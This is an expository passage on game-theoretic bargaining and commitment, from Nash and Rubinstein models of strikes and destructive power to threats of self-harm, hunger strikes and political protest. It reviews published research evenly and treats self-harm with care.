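States can also use costly signals to reassure a rival. A leader who publicly promises to stay out of a conflict risks a penalty for joining it. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, found that the public does punish such leaders, though less severely than those who back down from a threat.

Patell and Guest apply the idea to a possible future in which the United States is developing AI so powerful that other governments fear for their survival. Some might attack first to stop its development, so the United States would benefit from a credible promise not to use the AI to destroy them. The penalty for breaking that promise would have to exceed what even an aggressive American government could gain by breaking it. Otherwise, such a government could promise restraint, wait until it had the AI, and then attack.

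Few penalties seem likely to be that large. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if the United States benefited, and a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial after rapid economic growth. Accepting a loss in advance would prove little, since an aggressive government might gladly accept it for so large a prize. In signalling models, a player's type usually stays the same, whereas a government's intentions can change with its personnel or its power.

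Patell and Guest therefore also consider ways to make an attack difficult or impossible, which would remove the option rather than penalise its use. But they think weaker signals could still help if rivals doubt that AI would give the United States such an advantage. The signals would then only have to make the danger seem too small to justify the risk of a preventive war.

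## Destroying part of the gain during a negotiation

Destroying part of the gain during a negotiation can help a side even when each side already knows how much the other cares, because it changes what each would lose by failing to agree. A state that burns money in a crisis, by contrast, is trying to show how much it cares.

Suppose two sides can share a gain of 10 in any way they like. If they fail to agree, side 1 gets *d*₁ and side 2 gets *d*₂, which together form the disagreement point. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which also settled the dispute between Muthoo's union and employer, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what is left of the 10. Side 1 therefore receives

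*d*₁ + (10 − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = (10 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

If both disagreement payoffs are zero, each side gets 5. If side 1 arranges to lose 2 when talks fail, its share falls to 4, because it now needs the agreement more. If it can arrange that failure makes it lose 2 and the other side lose 4, its share rises to (10 − 2 + 4)/2 = 6. Under this formula, a threat raises the threatener's share only if it would hurt the other side more. Schelling's driver with the new car did not need to threaten the other driver with greater harm, because the other driver could only yield or crash. When two sides can divide the gain from avoiding a crash, they will take account of how much each fears it.

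### When both sides choose threats

In 1953 John Nash extended his bargaining theory to let the sides choose their own disagreement payoffs. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, describe these payoffs as the result of a separate game that the sides play if they fail to agree. If the sides can divide the gain freely, side 1's share depends only on *d*₁ − *d*₂, the difference between their disagreement payoffs. Side 1 therefore picks the threat that maximizes this difference, and side 2 picks the one that minimizes it.

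Suppose a strike would cost a union 2 and a firm 4, while a lockout, in which the firm shuts its workers out, would cost the firm 2 and the union 3. The strike threat moves the difference by 2 in the union's favour, and the lockout threat moves it back by 1. When both sides make their threats, the union gets (10 + 2 − 1)/2 = 5.5. They reach agreement, so neither side carries out its threat.

If the talks failed, however, the union would save 2 by not striking and the firm would save 2 by not locking workers out. Nash assumed that threats bind, so neither side could reconsider. Without that assumption, each side would dismiss the other's threat, and they would divide the gain equally.

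### Alternating offers

Determining whether a costly threat can be credible without binding anyone requires a model of what happens after a refusal. Ariel Rubinstein published the standard one in 1982. In it, one side proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counterproposal in the next round. They can continue forever, but both prefer to settle sooner.

Suppose the gain is 1 and both sides value a unit in the next round at *δ* today, where *δ* is less than 1. Let *x* be the share that a proposer gets. A side that refuses an offer becomes the next proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth *δx* now. The current proposer must therefore offer *δx* and can keep the rest, so *x* = 1 − *δx*, or

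*x* = 1/(1 + *δ*).

With *δ* at 0.9, the first proposer gets about 0.53 and the other side 0.47. As the rounds become shorter, *δ* approaches 1 and the split approaches 50-50. If one side is more patient than the other, it gets more.

Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, and that the sides agree immediately. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let *M* be the most that a proposer could get in any equilibrium and *m* the least. The other side can't get more than *δM* by refusing, so *m* is at least 1 − *δM*. It can also get at least *δm* by refusing, so *M* is at most 1 − *δm*. Therefore *M* − *m* is no greater than *δ*(*M* − *m*), which is possible only if *M* and *m* are equal.

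Binmore and colleagues show that, in this model, a side's option to quit after refusing an offer makes no difference when quitting is worth less to that side than continuing to bargain. With *δ* at 0.9, reducing the value of an opponent's option to quit from 0.3 to 0.1 would therefore gain a side nothing. To gain from damage, a side has to change what the other receives while the dispute continues.

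### Making a strike credible

*A letter to the editor on wage bargaining* (Haller and Holden, 1990) and *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1991) added a decision about striking to Rubinstein's model. A union and a firm bargain over how to divide a revenue of 1 in every period, and the union makes the first offer. After each refusal, the union either strikes, so that neither side earns anything in that period, or keeps working at the old wage, *w*₀. Once they agree on a new wage, it lasts for ever.

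Suppose the old wage is 0.4 and *δ* is 0.9. Ozkardas and Rusinowska (2012), in *Wage bargaining with discount rates varying in time under exogenous strike decisions*, set out what happens if the union follows a fixed rule about when to strike. With these numbers, the results are:

| When the union strikes | Union's income in a period when it refuses an offer | Firm's income in a period when it refuses an offer | Agreed wage |
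|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| After every refusal | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Only after the firm refuses | 0.4 | 0 | 0.72 |

The union does best by striking only after the firm turns down its offer. Refusing is then expensive for the firm, while the union can turn down a poor offer and still collect its old wage. Let *W* be the wage that the union proposes and *Z* the wage that the firm proposes. Each side offers just enough to make the other accept, so

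1 − *W* = *δ*(1 − *Z*) and *Z* = (1 − *δ*)*w*₀ + *δW*.

The solution is *W* = (1 + *δw*₀)/(1 + *δ*), which is about 0.716 here, and *Z* is about 0.684.

These calculations assume that the union follows the rule, but a strike costs it a period's wages and it could call the strike off. It strikes anyway because of what both sides expect to happen afterwards. If it strikes when it is supposed to, the firm offers 0.684 in the next round, which gives the union an average of 0.616 over all periods, with later ones counting for less. If it keeps working, both sides conclude that it will never strike, and the wage stays at 0.4.

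The opposite expectation is just as stable. If both sides are sure that the union will never strike, the firm will treat any strike as an aberration and offer no more than 0.4 afterwards. The union would lose wages for nothing, so it keeps working. The credibility of a threat to cause damage can thus depend on whether the other side is expected to reward the damage, and the payoffs alone do not determine that expectation.

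Even with favourable expectations, striking is worthwhile only if the union cares enough about the future. In this model, *δ*² must be at least *w*₀. If *δ* is 0.9, *δ*² is 0.81, so a union that already received 0.85 of the revenue would lose more than it gained by striking.

The rule in the table's last row also fails if the union is more patient than the firm, as Wilko Bolt pointed out in 1995. The firm then prefers to make an offer it knows the union will refuse, pay the old wage for another period and settle afterwards. The union can still gain from threatening to strike, but only with a more complicated strategy. Houba and Wen (2007), in *On Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, worked out the highest and lowest payoffs for every combination of the two sides' patience. They also found that when the two sides differ in patience, a delayed agreement can be better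 for both than many immediate ones.

A union may have other ways to hurt the firm, such as working strictly to the rules. Houba and Bolt (2000), in *Holdouts, backdating and wage negotiations*, found that the union's most effective action is the credible one that costs the firm most.

### Many equilibria, and delay

Models of strikes belong to a wider class that Avery and Zemsky's *Money Burning and Multiple Equilibria in Bargaining* (1994) treats together. "Money burning" here means imposing a cost after an offer is refused, whereas Row in the concert game burned her money before play began. Manzini's *Strategic Bargaining with Destructive Power* explains that such models have two extreme equilibria, one with no burning and one in which burning follows every refusal of the burner's offer. These two equilibria can support many other outcomes, because a side that departs from the agreed course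 can expect whichever extreme is worse for it.

In the wage example, any wage from 0.4 to 0.716 can be an equilibrium. Suppose both sides expect to agree on 0.55. If the union asks for more, both sides revert to the equilibrium without strikes and the union gets 0.4. If the firm refuses to pay 0.55, the union strikes and the firm has to offer 0.684 in the next round. Neither side gains by departing from 0.55.

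The same expectations can produce a strike that both sides know to be wasteful. Suppose they expect two rounds of strikes and then a wage of 0.55. On average the union gets 0.446 and the firm 0.365, although an immediate agreement would give them 0.55 and 0.45. If the union made a moderate offer at the start, the firm would take it as a sign that the union had given up striking, and the wage would stay at 0.4. If the firm made a moderate offer in the second round, the union would hold out for 0.684. That would leave the firm with 0.316, whereas waiting one more round is worth 0.405.

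In this example, such a strike can last at most three rounds, because a longer one would leave too little to make waiting worthwhile for both sides. If the old wage were 0.2, it could last five rounds. Fernandez and Glazer likewise concluded that a lower old wage allows longer strikes. Shorter rounds do not remove the delay, because more of them can pass before an agreement.

Busch and Wen generalised the model by letting the two sides play any game in each period without an agreement. In one of their examples, a side can help the other by 0.6 at a cost to itself of 0.2. Suppose side 1 does this whenever side 2 refuses its offer, and side 2 repays the cost in its next proposal. Side 2 is then 0.4 better off while it holds out, so it can insist on more. With *δ* at 0.9, side 1's share as first proposer falls from 0.53 to 0.32. Side 1 keeps helping because side 2 repays the cost only if side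 1 has helped.

In their other example, helping costs 1.1 and is worth only 0.9 to the recipient. Side 2 would lose by compensating side 1, so the arrangement fails and the only equilibrium is immediate agreement on Rubinstein's terms. Costly actions available during a dispute can therefore create many equilibria only if at least one side would gain from an action after paying the other side enough to perform it.

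### Destroying the object itself

A strike wastes a period's income but leaves the revenue of later periods intact. Bargainers can also do permanent damage to what they are bargaining over. *Bargaining and Destructive Power* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2007) describes how each side can use such damage to hurt the other without necessarily hurting itself. A union can neglect the firm's machinery, which removes the agreements that would have been most profitable for the firm. The management can switch to a technology that requires long working hours, which removes the agreements that the union would have liked best.

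The general model represents every possible agreement as a point on a graph, with side 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and side 2's on the vertical axis. The sides take turns. On each turn, a side can destroy any part of the set of agreements, up to some small area, and then proposes one that remains. Its best strategy is to destroy the agreements the other side likes most. If this went on, only a rectangle would be left, and its top right corner would be the best remaining agreement for both. Both sides can work out where that corner would be, so they settle there in the first round.

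If the two sides can destroy equal areas per turn, each would have removed the same amount by the end. The agreement therefore lies on the line from the disagreement point that cuts the original set into two equal areas. When the sides can freely divide a gain of 10, the set is a triangle and each side gets 5, as in Nash's solution. If side 1 can destroy three times as much per turn as side 2, the line divides the triangle in a ratio of three to one, and side 1 gets 7.5.

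The two theories predict different divisions when one side's best outcomes are already unavailable. Suppose a law prevents side 2 from receiving more than 6 of the 10. Nash's solution is still 5 each, because the law rules out only agreements that the sides would not have chosen. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, side 1 gets 5.8 and side 2 gets 4.2. Side 1 has an advantage because the law has already removed some of the outcomes that side 1 would have had to destroy. A side that gave up its own best outcomes in this model would weaken its own position.

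These results require that each side know exactly how much damage the other can do. Dasgupta and Maskin expect less informed bargainers to carry out some of the destruction, and suggest that strikes may partly be a way of learning about an opponent's power.

Manzini's model gives destructive power only to the union, and the damage hurts the union as well. Each time the firm refuses its offer, the union can destroy part of the total. If a fraction *s* of the total survives each time, there is an equilibrium in which the union immediately gets

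(1 − *sδ*)/(1 − *sδ*²).

With *δ* at 0.9 and a tenth of the total at risk after each refusal, the union gets about 0.70. In a second equilibrium, it never destroys anything and gets 0.53. These are the only two equilibria if strategies depend only on how much is left, as Manzini assumes. If strategies can also depend on past behaviour, any share between the two is possible, and agreement may be delayed.

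The threat is credible for much the same reason as the strike. After a refusal, a union that destroys a tenth of the total expects to get 0.57 of the original total in the next round. If it holds back, both sides expect no further destruction, and it gets only 0.47. The union can't credibly threaten to destroy too much at once, because too little would be left to reward it. The surviving fraction must be at least 1/(*δ*(1 + *δ*)), so the most it can threaten to destroy here is about 42 per cent. That threat would bring it 0.9 of the total.

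The union must also never run out of things to destroy. Suppose it could do damage only ten times. The tenth act would bring no further reward, so the union would not carry it out. Knowing this, the firm would not reward the ninth act either, and the same reasoning would rule out every earlier act. Manzini concludes that the union's threat is credible if it destroys a fixed percentage of what remains each time, but not if it destroys a fixed amount, because the total would eventually be gone.

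As both sides become very patient, the union's share in this equilibrium approaches 100%, however small the percentage it destroys. A patient union loses almost nothing by refusing an offer, while the firm always loses a tenth of the total by refusing one. In the strike model, the union's best wage approaches only 0.7 when the old wage is 0.4, because the income lost in one round becomes negligible.

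The extreme result requires that the union can destroy the same percentage in each round, however short the rounds are, but real damage usually takes time. If a week of destruction and a week of delay each reduced the total's value by the same percentage, the union would get only about two thirds when rounds are very short.

### Testing the theory against strikes

The main rival explanation of strikes is that the two sides have different information. A firm that says it cannot afford a rise may be lying, and enduring a strike is one way to show that it is telling the truth. In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) argue that private information makes costly disputes hard to avoid. They give a proof of Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that if a buyer and a seller cannot be sure that a trade would benefit them both, no voluntary procedure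 without a subsidy can guarantee that every beneficial trade takes place.

Disputes can also occur when both sides know the size of the gain. In an experiment that Barry Sopher published in 1990, pairs of people bargained over a sum of money that shrank with each round. They often failed to agree, even after they had gained experience. This does not confirm that they were playing one of Fernandez and Glazer's equilibria, since they may have been unsure how stubborn the other person was.

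In the simplest information model, strikes reveal how profitable a firm is, so wages should vary systematically with whether a strike occurs and how long it lasts. *Strikes and Wages* (1988) found no such relationship in a large sample of collective agreements. Fernandez and Glazer's theory is consistent with this result, but only because it allows a wide range of wages after a strike of any given length.

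Several studies have found that strikes are less common when workers' real wages have risen under the old contract. This pattern fits a model in which a higher old wage makes striking less attractive. But Cramton and Tracy's *Strikes and Holdouts* predicts the same pattern from a model with private information, in which the union chooses between striking and working under the expired contract.

*Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) reviews other evidence, which is mixed. In the United States in the 1970s, strikes were more common at firms whose share prices were harder to predict. This suggests that uncertainty makes strikes more likely, but the relationship disappeared in the 1980s. In Canada, bans on hiring replacement workers were associated with more strikes. Such bans make a strike more costly to the firm, so this result fits poorly with the view that the two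 sides try harder to avoid a strike when it would be more costly.

Strikes are also rare. John Kennan calculated that the United States never lost more than half of one per cent of its working days to strikes in any year between 1948 and 2005. Models with many equilibria are consistent with this, but also with far more strikes. Chun and colleagues find Fernandez and Glazer's strategies hard to justify in the real world, and say that so many equilibria make prediction nearly impossible. The models are therefore better evidence that fully informed sides could have reason to carry out costly threats than that unions actually strike for this reason.

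Chun and colleagues propose that fully informed sides may also fight because a strike can change the balance of power in later negotiations. In their model, both sides spend money in every period preparing for a possible strike, and a union that loses a strike dissolves. Suppose they spend 1 per period between them, the union would win half of all strikes, and *δ* is 0.9. A strike that costs them less than 4.5 in total then leaves them better off overall than bargaining for ever, because it may end the spending on preparations. Sides that care more about the future will accept a more expensive strike.

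## Threatening harm to oneself

A strike puts pressure on a firm by costing it money, whereas Schelling's man on the porch, who says he will stab himself unless the householder gives him $10, threatens damage that would fall almost entirely on himself. Unlike the island's attacker, the householder probably cares a little about the man's suffering, and would also have to deal with an injured man at the door.

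Schelling added that the man is more likely to get the $10 if his eyes are bloodshot. A calm person who had worked out the advantages of the threat would find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really was.

### Concern, dependence and credibility

The householder's decision depends on five quantities. Let *p* be the chance, in the householder's opinion, that the man will go through with it if refused. Let *D* be the harm to the man, *a* the weight that the householder gives to the man's losses compared with their own, *L* the householder's own loss if it happens, and *C* the cost of giving in. The householder does better by giving in if

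*p*(*aD* + *L*) > *C*.

Suppose the injury would be as bad for the man as losing $20,000, and the householder gives a stranger's losses 1/200 the weight of their own. Then *aD* is $100. If the shock and the lost evening would cost the householder another $100, the man gets his $10 as long as *p* is above 5 per cent. To get $100, he would have to raise *p* above 50 per cent. He could never get more than $200, even if the householder were certain he meant it.

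The term *aD* measures the target's concern for the person making the threat, and *L* measures the target's dependence on them. Either can be enough to make the target give in. A firm that doesn't care about its only engineer still loses if the engineer is hurt, and a parent who doesn't depend on a child may still give up a great deal to keep the child safe. A target who cares also loses less by giving in, because they share some of the other person's pleasure at getting their way.

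A threat of greater harm would hurt the target more, but the target is also less likely to believe it. Suppose the threatener may have some private reason to go through with the act, such as anger or conviction, and the target thinks its strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The threatener acts only if this reason outweighs the harm, so *p* is 1 − *D*/100. With *a* at 0.5 and *L* at 10, the results are:

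| Harm threatened (*D*) | Believed chance of the act (*p*) | Target's loss if it happens (*aD* + *L*) | Target's expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 80% | 20 | 16 |
| 40 | 60% | 30 | 18 |
| 60 | 40% | 40 | 16 |
| 80 | 20% | 50 | 10 |

A target who is asked to give up something worth 17 would give in to a threatened harm of 40 but not to one of 20 or 60. Schelling wrote that a deterrent threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, and in this example that difficulty starts to matter above 40.

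The best level of harm depends on how much the target cares. If *a* were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the threat of 40 would be worth only 8.4, less than the 10 that the threatener could get by threatening only the target's own loss. Threatening oneself is therefore a poor way to move someone who cares little. The threat may also reduce the target's concern. If the target resents the pressure and *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the threat of 40 is worth 10.8 instead of 18, and the demand for 17 fails.

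Schelling suggested that a threatener can make a large threat more believable by dividing it into small steps, or by starting something that gets worse over time. The first steps do little harm, so the target has less reason to doubt that the threatener will take them, and the target can still prevent the worst by giving in later.

### Coercive deficiency

The man on the porch has to do something terrible if the householder refuses, and the householder may doubt that he will. Coercive deficiency is effective because it leaves little such doubt. An office that has already spent its budget will close unless someone gives it more money, so *p* is close to 1.

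Suppose a legislature gives an office 12 for the year, to be spent at 1 a month, and the office spends it all by the end of September. Keeping the office open through December would cost another 3. If it closed, the lost services and complaints would be as bad for the legislature as losing 2 a month, or 6 in total. The legislature therefore pays the 3, even if it doesn't care about the office's staff.

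Schelling thought that weak governments sometimes benefit in the same way. A government that cannot collect taxes or control its balance of payments may receive aid that donors would deny to a more capable one. Its weakness may be genuine, and an observer often cannot tell whether anyone planned it.

One remedy for overspending, which Schelling called a "short tether", is to release the money in instalments. Suppose the legislature pays 1 each month and the office runs out a week early. The legislature loses about 0.5 if the office closes for that week and pays 0.25 if it stays open, so refusing the money leaves the legislature 0.25 worse off. But if one refusal gets the office to keep to its budget, the legislature saves 0.25 in each of the remaining eleven months. When the office ran out in September, refusing would have left the legislature 3 worse off.

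### The Samaritan's dilemma

People can gain from someone else's concern without making any threat or demand. In 1975 the economist James Buchanan described what he called the Samaritan's dilemma, in which a donor's willingness to help gives the recipient a reason to do less. These payoffs, with the donor's first, have the structure he had in mind:

| | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
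|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Donor refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The donor does better by helping, whatever the recipient does. The recipient knows this and does not work, so the donor gets 3 instead of 4. The donor would like to help only if the recipient works. If the recipient believed this condition, they would work, because they would get 3 by working and only 1 by not working. But once the recipient has chosen not to work, refusing to help would reduce the donor's payoff from 3 to 1. The condition is therefore not credible, just as the defender's promise to fight is not credible while it can still retreat across the bridge.

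Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman showed in 1990 how the dilemma affects saving. Suppose a child has $60,000 to live on for two years, and a parent has $100,000. In the second year, the parent will give the child enough to bring the child's share up to a third of the money they have left between them. Suppose the child's well-being depends on the product of the two years' spending, so the child would normally want to spend the same amount each year.

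If the child spends everything in the first year, the parent gives $33,333 in the second. Every $1,000 the child saves would reduce the gift by $667, so the child saves nothing. If the parent instead promised the same $33,333 in advance and refused to change it, the child would spread the money evenly and have $46,667 a year. This would make the child better off, and therefore the parent too, at no extra cost to the parent.

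Giving the money early also has a drawback, which Bruce and Waldman connected with Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem. Suppose the child could gain $10,000 in the second year by doing something that costs the parent $30,000. A child who expects a third of whatever the family has would end up about $6,700 worse off and would not do it. A child who had already received the final gift would keep the whole $10,000. The parent therefore has to choose between encouraging the child to save and encouraging the child to look after the family's interests.

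The child in this example ends up poorer than necessary and receives a larger gift as a result, without necessarily trying to exploit anyone. This matters for the evidence from biology and medicine, where an observer can see that help follows harm but cannot easily tell why the harm occurred.

### Young birds that take risks

The biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested in the 1970s that nestlings might blackmail their parents. Loud begging can attract predators, so the parents may bring food partly to keep the chick quiet. Natural selection should favour parents that respond, because losing a chick means losing a descendant.

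Alex Thompson and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2013 with pied babblers, southern African birds that live in groups whose adults all help to feed the young. Fledglings are safer in trees than on the ground. Hungry fledglings went to the ground more, and adults fed them more there. Fledglings that the researchers had fed spent more time under cover. A fledgling on the ground is already in danger and stays there until food arrives, so it does not need to convince anyone that it will carry out a threat.

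The result fits the blackmail hypothesis, but it may have a simpler explanation. Adult babblers find their food on the ground, so a hungry fledgling might go there to be near them, and feeding it there might take less effort. In a later experiment on the same species, Blackburn, Wiley and colleagues found that distance was one of several factors that affected how adults used mealworms to feed their young (*An Experimental Test of Central Place Foraging Theory*).

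Costly begging could also be an honest sign of hunger, without coercion. Early models predicted that begging would be honest at only one level of cost, proportional to what the parent sacrifices by responding. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019) showed in *One problem, too many solutions* that this prediction holds only if the cost of the signal doesn't depend on the chick's condition. That cost may differ between a hungry chick and a well-fed one, so measuring how much a chick risks can't by itself show whether it is informing its parents or pressuring them.

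### Self-harm and signals of need

Some anthropologists have applied similar reasoning to depression and self-harm in people. Their hypotheses about why such behaviour might have evolved remain disputed, and do not imply that a person in distress is calculating or insincere.

*Depression and suicidality as evolved credible signals of need in social conflicts* (Gaffney, Adams and colleagues, 2022) begins with people who have suffered something serious, such as an assault or a forced marriage, and need help that would demand a lot from their relatives. If the relatives also have reasons to doubt them, asking or crying may not be enough, because someone who was not in need could do the same. Withdrawing from work and company could persuade others that the need is real, because a person whose life was going well would lose more by it than someone whose efforts were already bringing little in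 return.

Withdrawal also deprives the relatives of that person's contribution to the family, and a spouse or a daughter is hard to replace. In the terms of the porch example, according to the hypothesis, withdrawal both gives information about how badly someone is suffering and raises *L*, the loss to the people around them.

Gaffney and colleagues gave each of 1,240 participants in the United States and India a story about a girl or woman who asked for help but had a possible motive for lying. In one story, a 13-year-old who had often interfered in her parent's relationships accused the parent's new partner of assaulting her, but had no evidence. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated their belief in the victim at 38 on average and their likelihood of helping at 37.

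The participants then read one of five continuations, chosen at random. The victim either asked again, cried, showed mild or more severe signs of depression, or attempted suicide. Belief and willingness to help both rose in that order. Compared with simply asking again, the suicide attempt raised belief by 21 points and willingness to help by 27. Participants who read about depression or a suicide attempt also became less likely to describe the victim as devious or jealous.

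Most of the effect on willingness to help came from the change in belief. Participants thus seem to have responded mainly to what they took as evidence of need, and the experiment provides little evidence that such behaviour works as a threat. Sympathy for mental illness does not explain the result either, because participants in a pilot study were much less willing to believe or help a victim who showed symptoms of schizophrenia.

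Direct evidence persuaded participants far more than suffering did. When they saw strong proof that the victim was telling the truth, such as a video, their average willingness to help was 88, compared with 49 after the earlier continuations. If the victim's relatives had taken her first request seriously and found such proof, she would have had no need to signal further.

The victims were fictional and all female, and participants gave up nothing by helping. Gaffney and colleagues acknowledge these limits in *Response to* (2023), a reply to two critics, Soper and Shackelford. The critics also suggested that participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Random assignment makes this less likely, since nobody knew what the other groups had read, but does not rule it out, because everyone answered the same questions before and after receiving new information.

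A more basic objection is that a signal has to reach someone, and people usually conceal self-harm. In reply, Gaffney and colleagues cite an analysis of 36 studies covering 14,601 people who died by suicide, 44.5 per cent of whom had communicated their intention. Its researchers thought the true figure was higher, but the studies recorded no such communication for more than half of the people.

Interviews also give limited support to the hypothesis. Only a few of the young women in *Seeing us Beyond the Cuts* described self-harm as a way to communicate distress, and those few had hidden it at first. One said it was not for attention, but so that others would know how much pain she was in. But a review of 30 studies cited by Gaffney and colleagues found that people sometimes use self-injury to seek help when other ways of getting it have failed.

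Gaffney and colleagues argue that a behaviour can have an evolved function that the individual does not intend. Trees, for example, grow tall because they compete for light, but they do not intend to. This means that the interviews can neither refute the hypothesis nor do much to confirm it. The main test must therefore be whether such behaviour generally brought enough help to outweigh the harm.

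The available records cannot settle that. Syme, Garfield and Hagen (2015) compared this hypothesis with a rival one using ethnographic texts from 53 cultures. Of 84 texts about suicidal behaviour that people survived, 30 described some later benefit, such as a family giving up plans for an unwanted marriage. Gaffney and colleagues re-examined the other 54 and found that 44 had no information about what happened afterwards. Benefits appeared in 36 per cent of all the texts, or 75 per cent of those with any follow-up.

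Both percentages leave out everyone who died. Ethnographers may also have been more likely to describe the aftermath when something changed. The figures are therefore not evidence that harming oneself improves a person's circumstances on average. Gaffney and colleagues accept that nobody has yet proved that the evolutionary benefits outweighed the costs.

Soper's theory instead treats suicide as a by-product of pain and human intelligence. Abed and St John-Smith (2024), in *Evolution and suicide*, think the theory explains a good deal but needs more scrutiny.

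Whichever theory is right, "manipulative" is a poor description of people who harm themselves. Gaffney and colleagues reject the word because it implies unfair control, whereas they hypothesize that the need is genuine. Self-injury is also strongly associated with suicide attempts, so dismissing it as a tactic could leave a person in serious danger without help.

### Suffering as protest

Political protesters often choose to suffer openly and say why, which makes their intentions easier to study. The sociologist Biggs, in *Self-inflicted suffering as protest*, notes that choosing to suffer "defies the logic of bargaining", in which each side tries to impose costs on its opponent. Striking workers lose wages, but Biggs points out in *When Costs are Benefits* (2014) that they would gladly let a wealthy supporter replace their pay. A hunger striker who secretly accepted food, however, would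 give up the suffering that made the protest effective.

Biggs argues that suffering mostly influences people other than the opponent. Mohandas Gandhi first used a fast as a political weapon in 1918, when employers in Ahmedabad had locked out their textile workers. Workers were gradually returning to work on the employers' terms, and some complained that Gandhi and another leader travelled by car and ate well while they went hungry. The next day Gandhi vowed to give up food and the car until the workers won a 35 per cent pay rise. He meant to strengthen the workers' resolve, but the fast also put pressure on the employers, and the two sides reached a compromise after two days.

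The complaint about the car suggests why the fast helped. Followers cannot see whether a leader is devoted to the cause or hopes to profit from it, but an opportunist would be unlikely to accept such hardship. Seeing a leader suffer for them can also make supporters feel obliged to do their part.

People can also show a wider public how much something matters to them by suffering for it. In the American South before 1960, shops that sold goods to black customers would not let them eat at the lunch counter. Defenders of segregation said merchants had a right to choose whom they served, and a distant observer could not easily tell how much the rule mattered to the people it excluded. When protesters went to jail over the rule, and stayed there although they could have paid a fine, they gave observers reason to think it mattered a great deal.

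A government with no sympathy for the protesters may still give way. In the formula for the man on the porch, *a* can be zero if *L* includes the anger of voters, allies or people who might join the movement. Some officials understood this. In 1962 Martin Luther King chose to serve 45 days in jail in Albany, Georgia, instead of paying a $178 fine, and the mayor secretly arranged for someone to pay it so that King would have to leave. The philosopher Lai argues that civil disobedience generally depends on such hardship, so authorities can weaken its message by declining to punish it.

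Biggs found much less evidence that suffering changes the minds of the authorities themselves. A senior British police officer in Bombay felt physically sick at having to use force against unresisting demonstrators and resigned in 1930. But at the Dharasana salt works that year, the lack of resistance seemed to enrage the police, who went on beating protesters they had already incapacitated.

Hunger strikes come closest to the threat on the porch, since the prisoner demands something and may die if the authorities refuse. They also have the gradual form that Schelling recommended, because the early days carry little danger and either side can stop before the end. Biggs, in *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, reports that one side backed down in the vast majority of cases. He estimates that at least 10,000 Irish Republicans went on hunger strike in this period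 and that six died. Connell, writing in *History Ireland*, puts the number of deaths between 1913 and 1922 at seven or more.

Fewer than one striker in a thousand died, but many strikes ended with a concession, so a government cannot infer from these figures that it could safely ignore the threat. It would need to know how many strikers would have died if it had always refused, and the records do not show that.

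The "Cat and Mouse" Act of 1913 let the British government concede less to hunger strikers. It could release starving prisoners and arrest them again once they had recovered, which prevented deaths without cancelling the sentences.

Biggs suggests that hunger strikes make less sense against a government that is already executing prisoners. Such a government has shown that it can tolerate their deaths, and the movement already has martyrs. Events in Ireland in 1923 fit this idea. Hunger strikes had won the release of some prisoners that spring, and according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, these successes encouraged a much larger strike later in the year. By then the new government had won a civil war, during which it had executed more than seventy prisoners, and it feared that those it released would start fighting again. The strike collapsed in November without a general release. One case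 isn't enough to tell how much of this outcome was due to the government's willingness to let prisoners die and how much to its fear of releasing them.

Third parties can also explain why neither side backs down. Karin Fierke devised the Warden's Dilemma, a model of compromise and self-sacrifice between unequal opponents, to analyse the Irish Republican Army's hunger strikes of 1980 and 1981. Denny (2019), in *The Warden's Dilemma as Nested Game*, argues that the dilemma resembles a nested game, in which each player's moves also affect another game elsewhere. A prisoner who gains nothing from the warden may still win support outside the prison, and a warden who would lose little to the prisoner by conceding may fear how others would react.

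An audience can also lose sympathy if it thinks protesters arranged their own suffering to influence it. Biggs finds that movements therefore often conceal their tactical reasons. An American journalist who covered the Indian protests of 1930 complained that newspapers reprinted his reports without the paragraphs explaining that the demonstrators had deliberately invited police violence. Some readers might have cared less if they had seen those paragraphs, much as the target's concern fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in the earlier example.

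The method also needs an audience that the rulers must answer to. The rulers of both British India and the American South were ultimately accountable to a democratic public with a free press. The historian D. A. Low thought that the Dutch in Indonesia would almost certainly have exiled Gandhi for life, and the French in Vietnam would probably have killed him. Even under more favourable conditions, the Indian and civil rights movements used coercion as well as suffering. Biggs gives a crucial role to this coercion, which included boycotts and sit-ins that cost white business owners money.

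## When both sides commit, and how a target resists

A prisoner who has vowed to starve and a government that has vowed never to give in may both be unable to yield. This problem does not arise in most of the models discussed so far, either because only one side can commit or because, as in Muthoo's model, both sides know exactly how much each would lose by backing down. When those conditions are relaxed, the two sides can make incompatible commitments.

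### Letters that cross in the post

Schelling imagined a society in which anyone who adds "cross my heart" to an offer is bound by it. When two people haggle face to face, the first to say the words wins. But if they bargain by letter, and an offer becomes binding as soon as it is signed, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible demands, and there is no sale.

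Suppose two sides are dividing a gain of 10, and each can either post a binding demand for 8 or wait. If only one posts a demand, the other accepts the remaining 2. If neither does, they settle on 5 each, and if both do, neither gets anything. It is an equilibrium for one side to commit and the other to wait, but the rules of the game don't determine which side commits. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits 60 per cent of the time. Committing then yields 0.4 × 8, or 3.2, and waiting yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5, which is also 3.2. Both sides commit, and so get nothing, 36 per cent of the time. They would be better off if neither could commit, because each would then get 5.

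Smaller demands do less damage. If the binding demand were for 6, each side would commit only 20 per cent of the time, because it would give up less by waiting. They would reach an impasse 4 per cent of the time, and each would expect to get 4.8.

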